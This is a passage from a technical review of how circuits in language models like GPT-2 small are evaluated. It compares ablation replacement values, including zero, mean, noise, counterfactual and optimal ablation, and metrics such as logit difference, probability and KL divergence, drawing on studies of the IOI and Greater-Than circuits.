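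In larger models, zero ablation can reduce accuracy so far that there is nothing left to measure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits by zeroing between 71% and 95% of the edges, and every model with at least 410 million parameters fell below 0.4% accuracy. Using average activations instead of zeros gave accuracies from 14% to 68% across the models. Zeroing whole node outputs instead of individual edges left the larger models with 35–90% accuracy, so the collapse came from combining zero ablation with edge-level removal.

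### Noise

Another way to get replacement values, which needs no second prompt, is to add random numbers to the embeddings of the important words, run the model on the result and store its activations. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this method with swapping words. On IOI, they either added noise to the second "John" or changed it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then ran GPT-2 small on the altered prompt, restored one head at a time to its original output, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

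The two methods detected different heads. With the probability of the right name as the measure, swapping detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Noise detected no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition Heads, but it also detected a Duplicate Token Head that swapping missed. On factual recall ("The Eiffel Tower is in") in the bigger GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

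Zhang and Nanda looked at the Name Movers' attention to see why. On normal prompts, these heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the names preserves this pattern but exchanges their roles. Noise splits the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers, brought back the whole logit difference on the swapped prompts but only about half of it under noise. The noise had therefore both hidden which name was repeated and disrupted the part of the network that uses this information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend swapping words wherever a suitable swap exists.

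### Paired counterfactual prompts

Resampled activations can come from a random prompt or from a counterfactual prompt written to match the original. A matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement activations are consistent with the kept ones except on the detail that was changed. In Li and Janson's comparison, resampling from matched prompts did only about 1.1 times as much damage as using the trained constant.

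Part of that advantage comes from incomplete removal. The counterfactual prompt depends on the original, so its activations can still carry information that helps with the task. Li and Janson call this partial ablation. Replacing activations with zeros, averages or values from random prompts is total ablation, because these values don't depend on the original prompt.

Replacing an activation with its value from a matched prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several counterfactuals for IOI to show how much this matters. If the original is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is "Mary", the second name. Three of the alternatives are:

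| Names in the counterfactual | Right answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John, the first name | The answer and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, the second name | The answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and the repetition |

A head might signal that the first of the two names is the repeated one. Its output is the same on the original sentence and on "Mary and John … Mary", so replacing one output with the other changes nothing, and a circuit without the head scores just as well. In "John and Mary … Mary", the second name is the repeated one, so an output taken from that sentence gives the wrong signal for the original, and the circuit needs the head.

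Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ only slightly to explore what a component does, and prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis to confirm a whole circuit. Zhang and Nanda's results show why one kind of counterfactual is not enough. They missed most of the three Name Movers when they altered the second "John", but almost every version of their method found all of them when they altered the first two names instead.

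Li and Janson note that writing the prompts takes human judgement for each new task, and that for some tasks, especially more general behaviours, a suitable pair may be difficult or impossible to find.

### Six choices in every experiment

Miller and colleagues identify six choices that go into any ablation experiment on a circuit, and one of them is the replacement value. The table shows what Wang and colleagues chose for IOI and what Conmy and colleagues chose for ACDC.

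| Choice | Options | IOI | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or paths through the network | Nodes for scoring, paths for discovery | Edges |
| Value | Zero, mean, noise, or another prompt | Mean | Counterfactual prompt |
| Token positions | All, or those the circuit specifies | Specified | All |
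| Direction | Ablate a normal run, or restore normal values in a counterfactual run | Ablate | Ablate |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

The direction of patching affects which components an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two components, A and B, that feed into a third. If the third needs both, then ablating either one in a normal run breaks the output, so the experimenter finds both. Restoring only one in a counterfactual run has no effect, because the other is still wrong. If either one is enough, ablating one has no effect while the other still works, but restoring either brings back the output. Redundant heads like the Backup Name Movers are of this second kind.

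The direction also changes what a score for a whole circuit means. An experimenter can ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the output stays the same, or restore the circuit in a counterfactual run and check that the normal output comes back. Both test faithfulness, but the second is less strict because a restored node's original signal can travel along every edge leading out of it, including edges outside the circuit. Ablating all the edges outside the circuit prevents this.

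Miller and colleagues compared seven studies from 2020 to 2023, including those that found the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits, and no two made the same six choices. The closest pairs differed in only one. The Greater-Than study, for example, ablated paths, while ACDC ablates edges. Three studies restored normal values inside the circuit, and the other four ablated everything outside it. A score of 90% for one of these circuits and 80% for another would therefore not show that the first is better.

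### The IOI circuit under other procedures

The published 87% score for the IOI circuit comes from the combination of choices in the table above. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit after changing the procedure.

The largest question was whether to ablate nodes or edges. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they scored it by replacing heads, which leaves every connection between two circuit heads intact, including those the description omits. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit, the scores were substantially higher, including the median of well over 100% mentioned earlier. Edge ablation keeps fewer connections, so the additional ones it removes must, on balance, have been reducing the logit difference. It also matches the published description most closely.

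Three other changes had consistent effects:

- Resampling from the three-name prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at all token positions, without distinguishing the ones the circuit specifies, gave lower scores.
- Using more prompts to compute the average gave higher scores. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. An average over so few sentences still leans towards the names that happen to occur in them, which may push the model towards particular wrong answers.

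The score also depends on the order of averaging and on the order of the names in the sentence.

The other circuits that Miller and colleagues tested were also sensitive, though not always in the same way. When they ablated edges in the Docstring circuit, replacing activations with averages gave much higher scores than resampling. Scores were low when they took account of token positions, whereas doing so had raised scores on IOI. They conclude that the Docstring circuit performs significant computation at positions that its description leaves out.

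The third circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with averages, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport (resampling), it was never right, because those values pointed to the wrong sport. Keeping the circuit intact and resampling the rest also gave 0%, so subtracting the baseline would not raise the circuit's score. This does not refute the original study, which looked for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a complete circuit.

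### A compiled model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit for IOI, so it is hard to say which of these scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Because the weights come from a program instead of training, researchers know what each component does.

One of these models, X-Proportion, reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y x z x w" the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. The model has two layers with one head each, but it uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. The MLP marks which letters are "x", and the head averages these marks over the positions up to the current one. To do this, the head needs each letter's position, which it receives along a separate edge directly from the input. The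 model uses nothing else from this edge.

Whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

1. With zero ablation, the position information disappears and the head can no longer limit its average to earlier letters. If it averaged over all five letters instead, it would output 2/5 at every position. The circuit therefore needs the edge.
2. With resample ablation, the edge carries its value from another sequence, such as "z w w y x". The third letter is different, but it is still in third position. The replacement contains the same position information as the original, so the output stays the same and the circuit does not need the edge.

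Mean ablation would also preserve the position information if the experimenter computed a separate average at each position, but an average pooled over all positions would destroy it.

Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring, a gradient-based method that estimates the effect of ablating whole nodes. Their reference circuit included the position edge, which is correct for zero ablation. But all three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, for which the edge is not needed, so they appeared to miss part of the circuit.

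Miller and colleagues changed the reference to the edges that resampling requires. They also adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring, which had both ablated nodes, to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the reference perfectly on X-Proportion and on a second compiled model that reverses a sequence. These models are so small that perfect recovery is weak evidence of how the methods would do on GPT-2 small, but it does show that the earlier shortfall came from the comparison, not the search. The same problem can affect any test that compares a discovered circuit with one found by hand using a different ablation.

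### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine the best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. In X-Proportion, for example, the zero-ablation circuit is correct if working out the positions is part of the task, and the resampling circuit is correct if the positions are given. For IOI, they likewise suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation for studying how the model picks the right name, given that a name comes next.

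On this reading, the sensitivity of the scores is harmless as long as researchers state the task precisely, because two different scores for one circuit then measure different things. But the choice of prompts determines what the task includes more than the type of ablation does. Replacing activations with their average over general text would also remove the information that a name comes next, and would avoid the problems of inserting zeros.

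This reading does not explain all of Miller and colleagues' results. Resampling from the three-name prompts and averaging over them both keep the information that is constant across those prompts and remove the information that varies. If the ablation only defined the task, both methods would define the same one, but their scores differ. The score also changes with the number of prompts in the average, which is even clearer evidence because using more prompts only gives a more accurate estimate of the same quantity. In Li and Janson's terms, choosing what to delete can define a task, but spoofing is a side effect of the replacement. A score mixes the two, and their measurements suggest that spoofing is the larger part for zeros, averages and random resampling.

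Often, no choice is clearly correct either. Miller and colleagues give one firm rule, that a circuit should be tested in the form its description specifies. A circuit described as edges should be tested with edge ablation, and one described at particular positions with position-specific ablation. They give no such rule for choosing between averages and resampling. The IOI test already has at least eight versions, since a researcher can ablate nodes or edges, use averages or resampling, and ablate at all positions or only specified ones. A researcher who tried all eight and reported the best result would get a higher score without improving the circuit.

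The choice of replacement can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits in every model had a small but statistically significant advantage under resampling on the kind of input used to find them. The advantage vanished under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation, so the study attributes it to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation. Geng and colleagues find that switching to zeros or averages can reverse which of two circuits scores higher.

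*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models to languages with little training data, shows how a replacement can favour the wrong components. One of the sets of heads it tested was chosen for having almost no relevance to the task. In the 3-billion-parameter model, keeping only these heads and zeroing the others gave better results on several languages than keeping only the circuit. But removing these heads did much less harm than removing the circuit. The high score may therefore reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that had been interfering.

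Some results hold up under different replacements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they are to be backups on IOI, and scores the ranking on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on whether the replacement was zeros, averages, resampled values or noise. The paper's own method, which accounts for how heads compensate for one another, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. However, the score measures only how well a method orders the heads, and the order can stay stable even when the size of each head's effect does not.

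A simple way to check for this is to repeat the experiment with a second replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and reruns them with averages. The check is particularly useful after an automated search, because the search selected edges under only one replacement. On X-Proportion, a search with resampling can discard the position edge and still get a perfect score, even though the full model uses that edge on every input. The resulting circuit would fail if it were tested with zeros.

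## Fitting the replacement values to raise the score

The trained constant that Li and Janson used to measure spoofing can also replace everything outside a circuit. This method, which they call optimal ablation, uses gradient descent to choose replacement values that bring the ablated model's output as close as possible to the full model's. A circuit's score then depends on thousands of fitted numbers as well as on its edges, so a high score could come from either.

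### The constant with the lowest loss

Li and Janson start by asking how well a model could do on a task without a given component. To simulate its absence, the experimenter may change only that component's value, and the new value must carry no information about the prompt. Optimal ablation uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, and M(x; a) is its output when the component's value is fixed at a. L is the distance between the two outputs, usually the KL divergence, and E is the average over the task's prompts.

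The choice of replacement value affects the measured KL divergence. Suppose a model chooses between "Mary" and "John", always gives the right name a probability of 100%, and gets all its information from one component. If it lost that information and favoured neither name, it would give each a probability of 50%, and the divergence would be 0.69, all of it due to deletion. If the component's value from a "John" prompt were inserted into a "Mary" prompt instead, the model would give "John" a probability of 100% and the divergence would be infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, but the second also spoofs the model by supplying information for the wrong name. A good constant makes later nodes behave as if they had no information, or as if several prompts were equally likely.

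No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss than a*. The proof is short:

1. Let g(a) be the average loss over all prompts when the component is fixed at a. By definition, g is lowest at a*.
2. Zero ablation and mean ablation each insert a single value, so their losses are g(0) and g(mean). Neither can be below g(a*).
3. Resampling from random prompts inserts a value drawn at random. Because the draw is independent of the current prompt, the expected loss is the average of g over the possible draws, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum.

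The third step fails for matched counterfactual prompts, whose activations depend on the original prompt.

If everything after the component were linear and the loss were squared error, a* would be the component's mean. Real networks are not linear, and the two can give very different losses. When Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers one at a time on IOI, the average loss was 0.0405 with means, 0.0296 with counterfactual activations, and 0.0035 with trained constants. The median component did almost equally well with counterfactual activations and trained constants, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference between those two averages.

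Optimal ablation does not eliminate spoofing, because a component that always sends a strong, specific signal may have no neutral value. The model could instead be trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero so that later nodes learn to treat zero as missing information. But this produces a different model from the one under study, and it encourages the model to spread its computation over redundant components.

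A trained constant may also be a value that the component never produces, which was Redwood's objection to zeros and averages. Li and Janson answer that a model's activations almost determine one another, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. They care instead about whether the replacement gives later nodes false information. This is a fair answer to Redwood's objection, but a constant could also make later nodes perform useful computation that they normally don't.

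### Training the constants and the mask together

For a whole circuit, the best constants depend on which edges the circuit keeps. Li and Janson therefore train them alongside the mask, using Uniform Gradient Sampling. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw five prompts and run each one twelve times, with a different random mask each time.
2. On every removed edge, send the current constant of the node it comes from. On a fractional edge, send a blend of the constant and the original activation.
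3. Measure the KL divergence from the full model, then adjust the probability of keeping each edge and the value of each constant to reduce the loss.

The constants are fitted only on fully removed edges. The best constant for a partly removed edge complements the original activation still passing through, so it may be a poor replacement once the edge is fully removed.

ACDC would need new constants for every circuit it considers. It tests more than 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and Li and Janson use 10,000 training batches per circuit, so one search would take about 325 million batches. EAP scores all the edges before there is a circuit to fit constants to. To compare these methods with their own, Li and Janson ran both with counterfactual activations and fitted constants to the finished circuits. They also discarded the constants from their own search and refitted them from the averages,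 so that every circuit got the same amount of fitting.

A head's constant has 64 numbers and an MLP layer's has 768. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so one constant for each gives 9,216 + 9,216 = 18,432 free values. The single-component experiments used separate constants for different positions. For circuits, Li and Janson train one constant per node and use it at every position except the first, which holds the same padding token in every prompt. The total therefore doesn't depend on prompt length. It rises to 19,200 with a constant for the token input, whose edges the search can also remove. A circuit with 1,000 edges leaves out at least one edge from nearly every node, so it uses nearly all these constants.

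Giving each edge its own constant would have required about 4.1 million values. Li and Janson decided against this partly because it might increase the model's computational capacity. Sharing constants across positions puts optimal ablation at a disadvantage, because averages and resampled activations vary by position. The proof does not guarantee that a shared constant will do better than these position-specific values, so optimal ablation's lower losses are an experimental result.

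Sharing also removes the need for prompts whose words line up. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city" shifts every later word by one position, so resampling from the longer sentence would replace the activation for "city" with the one for "a". Li and Janson expect this to matter more as researchers move from templates to ordinary text.

### Lower losses and the hand-found circuits

On IOI, Li and Janson compared the best circuits their search found under each replacement method. At 1,000 edges, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual activations, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with resampling. The gap was larger for smaller circuits. Part of the advantage over resampling arises because IOI has several templates, so a random prompt often has a different sentence structure.

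They then compared the optimised circuits with ones researchers had found by hand. The table shows how much lower the optimised circuits' losses were.

| Replacement | Size of optimised circuit | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Same as hand-found | 29% | 42% |
| Other methods | Smaller than hand-found | 84–85% | 70–84% |

The hand-found circuits are fairly close to the best possible for their size under optimal ablation, but under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges easily beat them. Li and Janson see this as support for optimal ablation. The hand-found circuits come from detailed study of what each component does, so they probably contain the important components, and a method that scores them poorly may mostly be measuring spoofing by the removed components.

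The same numbers may also arise because fitted constants help any circuit. If the constants partly make up for whatever a circuit lacks, the differences between circuits' scores shrink, and a hand-found circuit will score closer to the best one even if it is wrong. The argument also assumes that the hand-found circuits are good, although the IOI circuit failed the hardest completeness test that Wang and colleagues ran. Geng and colleagues point out that a circuit can score well under any ablation because its computation suits the replacement signals. Optimal ablation adjusts those signals to suit the circuit.

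Li and Janson's factual recall experiment fits their explanation better, because the constants increased the differences between components. In GPT-2 XL, they either added noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", or replaced them with a constant trained on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. They then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, the best group recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%. With noise, the figures were 20.2% and 7.0%. But this experiment removes only the subject, which leaves far less room for fitting than replacing almost every edge in the network.

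### A path the model never uses

A small constructed example shows how fitted constants can give a perfect score to the wrong circuit. The model's output is

h(x) + ReLU(s(x) + b)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The components h and s always have the same value, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4 equally often. The component b is always −5. The sum s + b is therefore at most −1, so the ReLU path always contributes zero, and the model's output is h.

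Suppose a circuit keeps only the path from s through the ReLU, and an experimenter replaces h and b.

| Replacement for h and b | Output when s is 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| Constants of 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| Averages (2.5 and −5) | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Resampled values | h from a random input | 2.5 |

With b at 0, the ReLU passes s through unchanged, and since s equals h, the output is perfect. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour through a path that the model never uses. The correct circuit, which keeps only h, also gets a perfect score, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Zero ablation has the same problem here because it happens to insert the same values. Averages and resampled values leave b at −5, which keeps the path inactive.

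The fault is in the definition of a*, and training does not always find such constants. Li and Janson start training from the averages. In this example, the ReLU is off for every input there, so the gradient for b is zero and training leaves b at −5. If b were normally −3.5, the path would be active for the largest input, and training with squared error would raise b until the path was active for all four inputs.

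In a real network, the constants from removed edges act as extra biases on the nodes the circuit keeps. They can switch neurons on or change where a head attends. Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation can only reduce the computation available to a model, because it adds constants but no new transformations. The example fits that description, since the ReLU was already in the model, but the constants still let the circuit use it in a new way.

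Li and Janson acknowledge in their limitations section that optimal ablation "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used" for a task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. But GPT-2 small's IOI circuit contains such a mechanism, the Backup Name Movers. A search could keep these heads, drop the regular Name Movers and fit constants that activate the backups.

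Li and Janson also note that researchers who prune networks to make them smaller sometimes train a bias to replace the removed parts. The remaining parts of a pruned network can take on new roles as long as the network works, but a circuit is supposed to describe the original network, so its parts should keep their original roles.

### Random circuits and held-out prompts

Li and Janson compared their optimised circuits with random ones to check whether fitting the constants effectively trained the model to do the task. The random circuits had 400–500 edges for IOI and 200–300 for Greater-Than. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model.

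| Replacement | IOI, random | IOI, optimised | Greater-Than, random | Greater-Than, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.53 | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.033 |
| Resample | 6.53 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 0.056 |
| Counterfactual | 4.26 | 0.19 | 1.79 | 0.021 |
| Optimal | 2.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.029 |

On IOI, the constants reduce the loss of random circuits by 36% compared with counterfactual activations. A constant can supply what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, though not which name is right. This may explain part of the gain. The random circuits are still about 15 times worse than the optimised one. Li and Janson fitted the constants for 200 batches in these tests, rather than 10,000, but a smaller check suggested that further training would not help the random circuits much.

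The results show that constants cannot make every set of edges perform the task. But random circuits are easy to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits beat all 100 of the random edge sets it was compared with. A circuit like the ReLU path is harder to detect, because a search would select it for working well with fitted constants.

Li and Janson do not describe a separate set of test prompts for the circuit experiments. Their search draws about 50,000 prompts, so the constants are unlikely to be fitted to individual sentences, but they could still be fitted to the templates. Researchers could measure this by fitting the constants on one dataset and scoring the circuit on another with different templates. A sharp drop in the score would mean that much of it had come from tuning.

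A separate dataset would not expose the silent path, though, because constants of 0 work for every input between 1 and 4, including inputs not used in the fitting. To catch this kind of error, researchers need to score circuits that they know are wrong. In a model with a built-in circuit, they could exclude the true edges from the search and see how good a score it can still reach with fitted constants. If the wrong circuits score nearly as well as the true one, a good score under optimal ablation is weak evidence that a circuit is right.

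*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) fits constants to IOI and Docstring circuits and measures how well the circuits' answers agree with the full model's, including on the model's errors. Fitting improved agreement for some of the Docstring circuits, but large gaps remained on IOI. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the IOI circuit worked much better, raising agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on held-out prompts. This counts against the idea that constants make up for whatever a circuit lacks. However, the circuits were fixed before the fitting began, so the study does not show what happens when a search chooses edges and constants together.

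### Optimal ablation in the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues included a simplified form of optimal ablation as a baseline in their 2025 benchmark, MIB. To save computation, they fitted each component's constant separately before the search began, instead of training the constants with the mask. They also fitted the constants to the task's correct answers rather than to the full model's output. They used separate training and validation prompts and stopped fitting when the validation loss no longer improved. EAP then used the constants to score edges.

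The benchmark then graded every circuit with counterfactual activations, so the constants affected which edges EAP chose but not how the circuits were scored. The table shows how far the faithfulness score was from 1, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Replacement used by EAP | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
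| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Optimal ablation did about as well as averages on IOI and better on multiple choice, but it scored lower than counterfactual activations in all three cases. The order was the same on a private test set, except that optimal ablation scored 0.01 higher than counterfactual activations on multiple choice. Mueller and colleagues did not run it on the larger models because it would have taken too long. The running time may also discourage other researchers from using it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, lists it as an alternative to zero ablation but uses averages for its second set of experiments.

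Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual activations to score best, because the search and the grading would then use the same replacement. They also tested the methods on a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could measure directly how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, EAP scored 0.78 with averages, 0.77 with optimal ablation and 0.73 with counterfactual activations. This is only one model, but the advantage of counterfactual activations disappeared when the grading no longer used them.

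## Logit difference, probability and KL divergence as measures

GPT-2 small produces a logit for each of about 50,000 tokens. Most studies score a circuit by reducing this output to a logit difference, a probability or a KL divergence. The same circuit can score very differently on these measures, and a search can select different components depending on which measure it uses.

### Three measures of one output

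If z(t) is the logit of token t, the measures are

logit difference = z(right answer) − z(wrong answer)

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)), summed over all tokens s

KL divergence = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

In the last formula, P is the full model's distribution and Q is the circuit's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model can output only three tokens: "Mary" (right), "John" (wrong) and "them". The table compares the full model with two invented circuits.

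| Run | Logits (Mary, John, them) | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5, 2, 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | 3, 0, 6 | 3 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| Circuit 2 | 5, 0, 2 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Circuit 1 recovers 100% of the logit difference, but it gives "them" a probability of 95%. The logit difference depends only on the two names' logits, so changes to other tokens' logits don't affect it. It also stays the same if both names' logits rise or fall by the same amount, as they do here.

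Circuit 2 gives the right answer, "Mary", the same probability as the full model does, but swaps the probabilities of the other two tokens. The probability of "Mary" therefore does not reflect the swap, while the logit difference rises to 5, which is 167% of the full model's.

KL divergence covers every token, but it weights each one by its probability in the full model. For circuit 1, "Mary" contributes 2.84 nats, "John" 0.14 and "them" −0.03. Nearly all the divergence comes from the probability that "Mary" lost, and almost none comes directly from the probability that "them" gained. Measuring in the other direction, from the circuit to the model, would give 4.6 nats. KL divergence also does not depend on which answer is right, so it cannot distinguish a circuit that does better than the model from one that does worse.

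Some of what the logit difference leaves out is irrelevant to the task. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. The head affects the model's output but does not help it choose between "Mary" and "John", so they argue that it does not belong in the IOI circuit. The logit difference excludes such a head, while probability and KL divergence may include it. But Circuit 1 shows that a circuit can also lose the information that a name comes next and still get a perfect logit difference score.

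The logit difference also needs one right and one wrong answer, but Greater-Than has many of each. If the first year ends in 32, there are 67 valid endings and 33 invalid ones. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the difference between the summed valid and invalid logits by 34. Comparing averages instead of sums fixes this, though an ending with almost no probability then counts as much as a likely one. For tasks like this, Hanna and colleagues use the probability difference, as the original Greater-Than study did.

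None of these measures records whether the circuit gives the same answer as the model. Geng and colleagues point out that a small change can flip an answer when the model is nearly undecided, while a larger change elsewhere may leave it the same. For example, if only two names are possible and the probability of "Mary" falls from 52% to 48%, the answer changes but the KL divergence is only 0.003. If it falls from 99% to 60%, the answer is the same and the divergence is 0.46. In their experiments, the circuit with the better score sometimes reproduces the model's answers less well, whether the score is based on KL divergence, logit difference or probability difference.

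### Components that push against the right answer

The choice of measure matters most for components like the Negative Name Movers, which lower the right answer's logit. Suppose three components add 3, 2 and −2 to the logit difference, and the model can output only the two names. The table shows the effect of leaving some of these components out of a circuit. The loss on the right answer is −ln P, which language model training minimises.

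| Components kept | Logit difference | Probability of right answer | Loss on right answer | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 and −2 (full model) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

Dropping the negative component raises the logit difference to 5, so a search that treats a higher logit difference as better will leave this component out. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by ranking edges by the absolute size of their effect. They note that keeping the edges with the highest positive scores would give a circuit that does better on the task but lacks important components that hurt performance. A search can also aim to match the model's logit difference. Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark scores the two aims separately, using CPR for a higher logit difference and CMD for one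 equal to the model's.

An increase in logit difference has little effect on probability when the right answer's probability is already close to 1. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%. Raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two percentage points, and so does raising it from −6 to −4. When measured by probability, the same contribution from a component can therefore look large or negligible, depending on the logit difference the other components produce.

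Zhang and Nanda found that this problem also occurs when the probability is near zero. They swapped the second "John" for "Mary", as described earlier, and restored GPT-2 small's heads one at a time. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both Negative Name Movers, but probability detected only one. The original correct name had an average probability of 0.03 on the swapped prompts, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, which is most of the possible drop.

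Other counterfactuals changed how far the correct name's probability could fall. With noise, that name kept a probability of 0.13, and the probability measure detected both heads. With three unrelated names, its probability was 0.0005 and the measure detected neither head, though logit difference still detected both. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise against using probability. They prefer logit difference and consider KL divergence a reasonable alternative.

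The measure also affected which helpful heads they found. With noise, they detected none of the three Name Movers using probability and one using logit difference. They detected two of the four S-Inhibition Heads using probability and three using logit difference. Under noise, probability and KL divergence marked one Duplicate Token Head as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Logit difference gave this head a smaller negative effect. Zhang and Nanda blame the noise, because the head largely stopped detecting the repeated name when the second "John" was noisy.

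Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". To test this, Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at each token and added up the effects across layers. The table shows the total for the subject's last token divided by the total for its middle tokens.

| Counterfactual | Probability | Logit difference |
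|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token clearly matters most when effects are measured by probability. When they are measured by logit difference, its lead is small with swapped subjects, and the middle tokens matter more with noise. The evidence for the hypothesis thus depends heavily on the measure. These experiments restore one head or a few layers at a time, so they show how a measure affects the search for components, but not how it affects the score of a whole circuit.

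### What a search with KL divergence keeps

KL divergence rises when a circuit is too confident or not confident enough, but in the table of three components it rises less when the circuit is too confident. Exceeding the model's logit difference by 2 gives a KL divergence of 0.05 nats, while falling short by 2 gives 0.17. The model is already confident, so extra confidence changes its probabilities very little. This may explain why ACDC, even with KL divergence, recovered the Negative Name Movers only at very small thresholds.

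The last row of the table is another case of cancellation, like edges C and D in the earlier four-edge network. Scoring by KL divergence therefore keeps negative components only when removing them changes the output, given everything else the circuit leaves out.

Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits using either KL divergence or each task's own measure, then graded all the circuits on the task's own measure, so KL divergence had no built-in advantage. As described earlier, switching to KL divergence removed EAP-IG's shortfall on IOI. When they later selected the smallest circuit for each task that reached a faithfulness score of 0.85, all of the selected circuits came from activation patching or EAP-IG with KL divergence, and none from EAP or EAP-IG with the task's own measure. Using the same measure for searching and grading therefore does not guarantee a better grade.

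These grades do not show whether the KL circuits describe the model better. Hanna and colleagues suspected that their hypernymy circuit, which came from a KL search, omitted negative heads. A circuit can also get a perfect score if it leaves out a helpful and a harmful component together.

### Matching the model or the correct answers

Researchers also choose whether to compare the circuit with the full model or with the correct answers. They can measure how close the circuit's average loss on the correct answers is to the model's. In the three-component example, the full model has a loss of 0.05 and the circuit without the negative component has a loss of 0.01, so the circuit does better on the correct answers than the model it is supposed to explain.

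Li and Janson argue that this can happen in real models because a language model has to handle all kinds of text, and may perform worse on one task in order to do better on others. For example, a component that lowers the probability of repeating a name could hurt performance on IOI but help with other sentences. A search that selects only the components that give the best performance on IOI will leave out this component, even though it affects the model's output on every IOI prompt.

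Comparing the circuit with the full model removes this incentive. KL divergence is never negative, and the full model's divergence from itself is 0, so no circuit can score better than the model. A component that makes the model less accurate can then be included in the circuit because it helps reproduce the model's mistakes. Li and Janson support this with an argument rather than an experiment, but the CodeLlama circuit described earlier did solve some puzzles that the full model got wrong.

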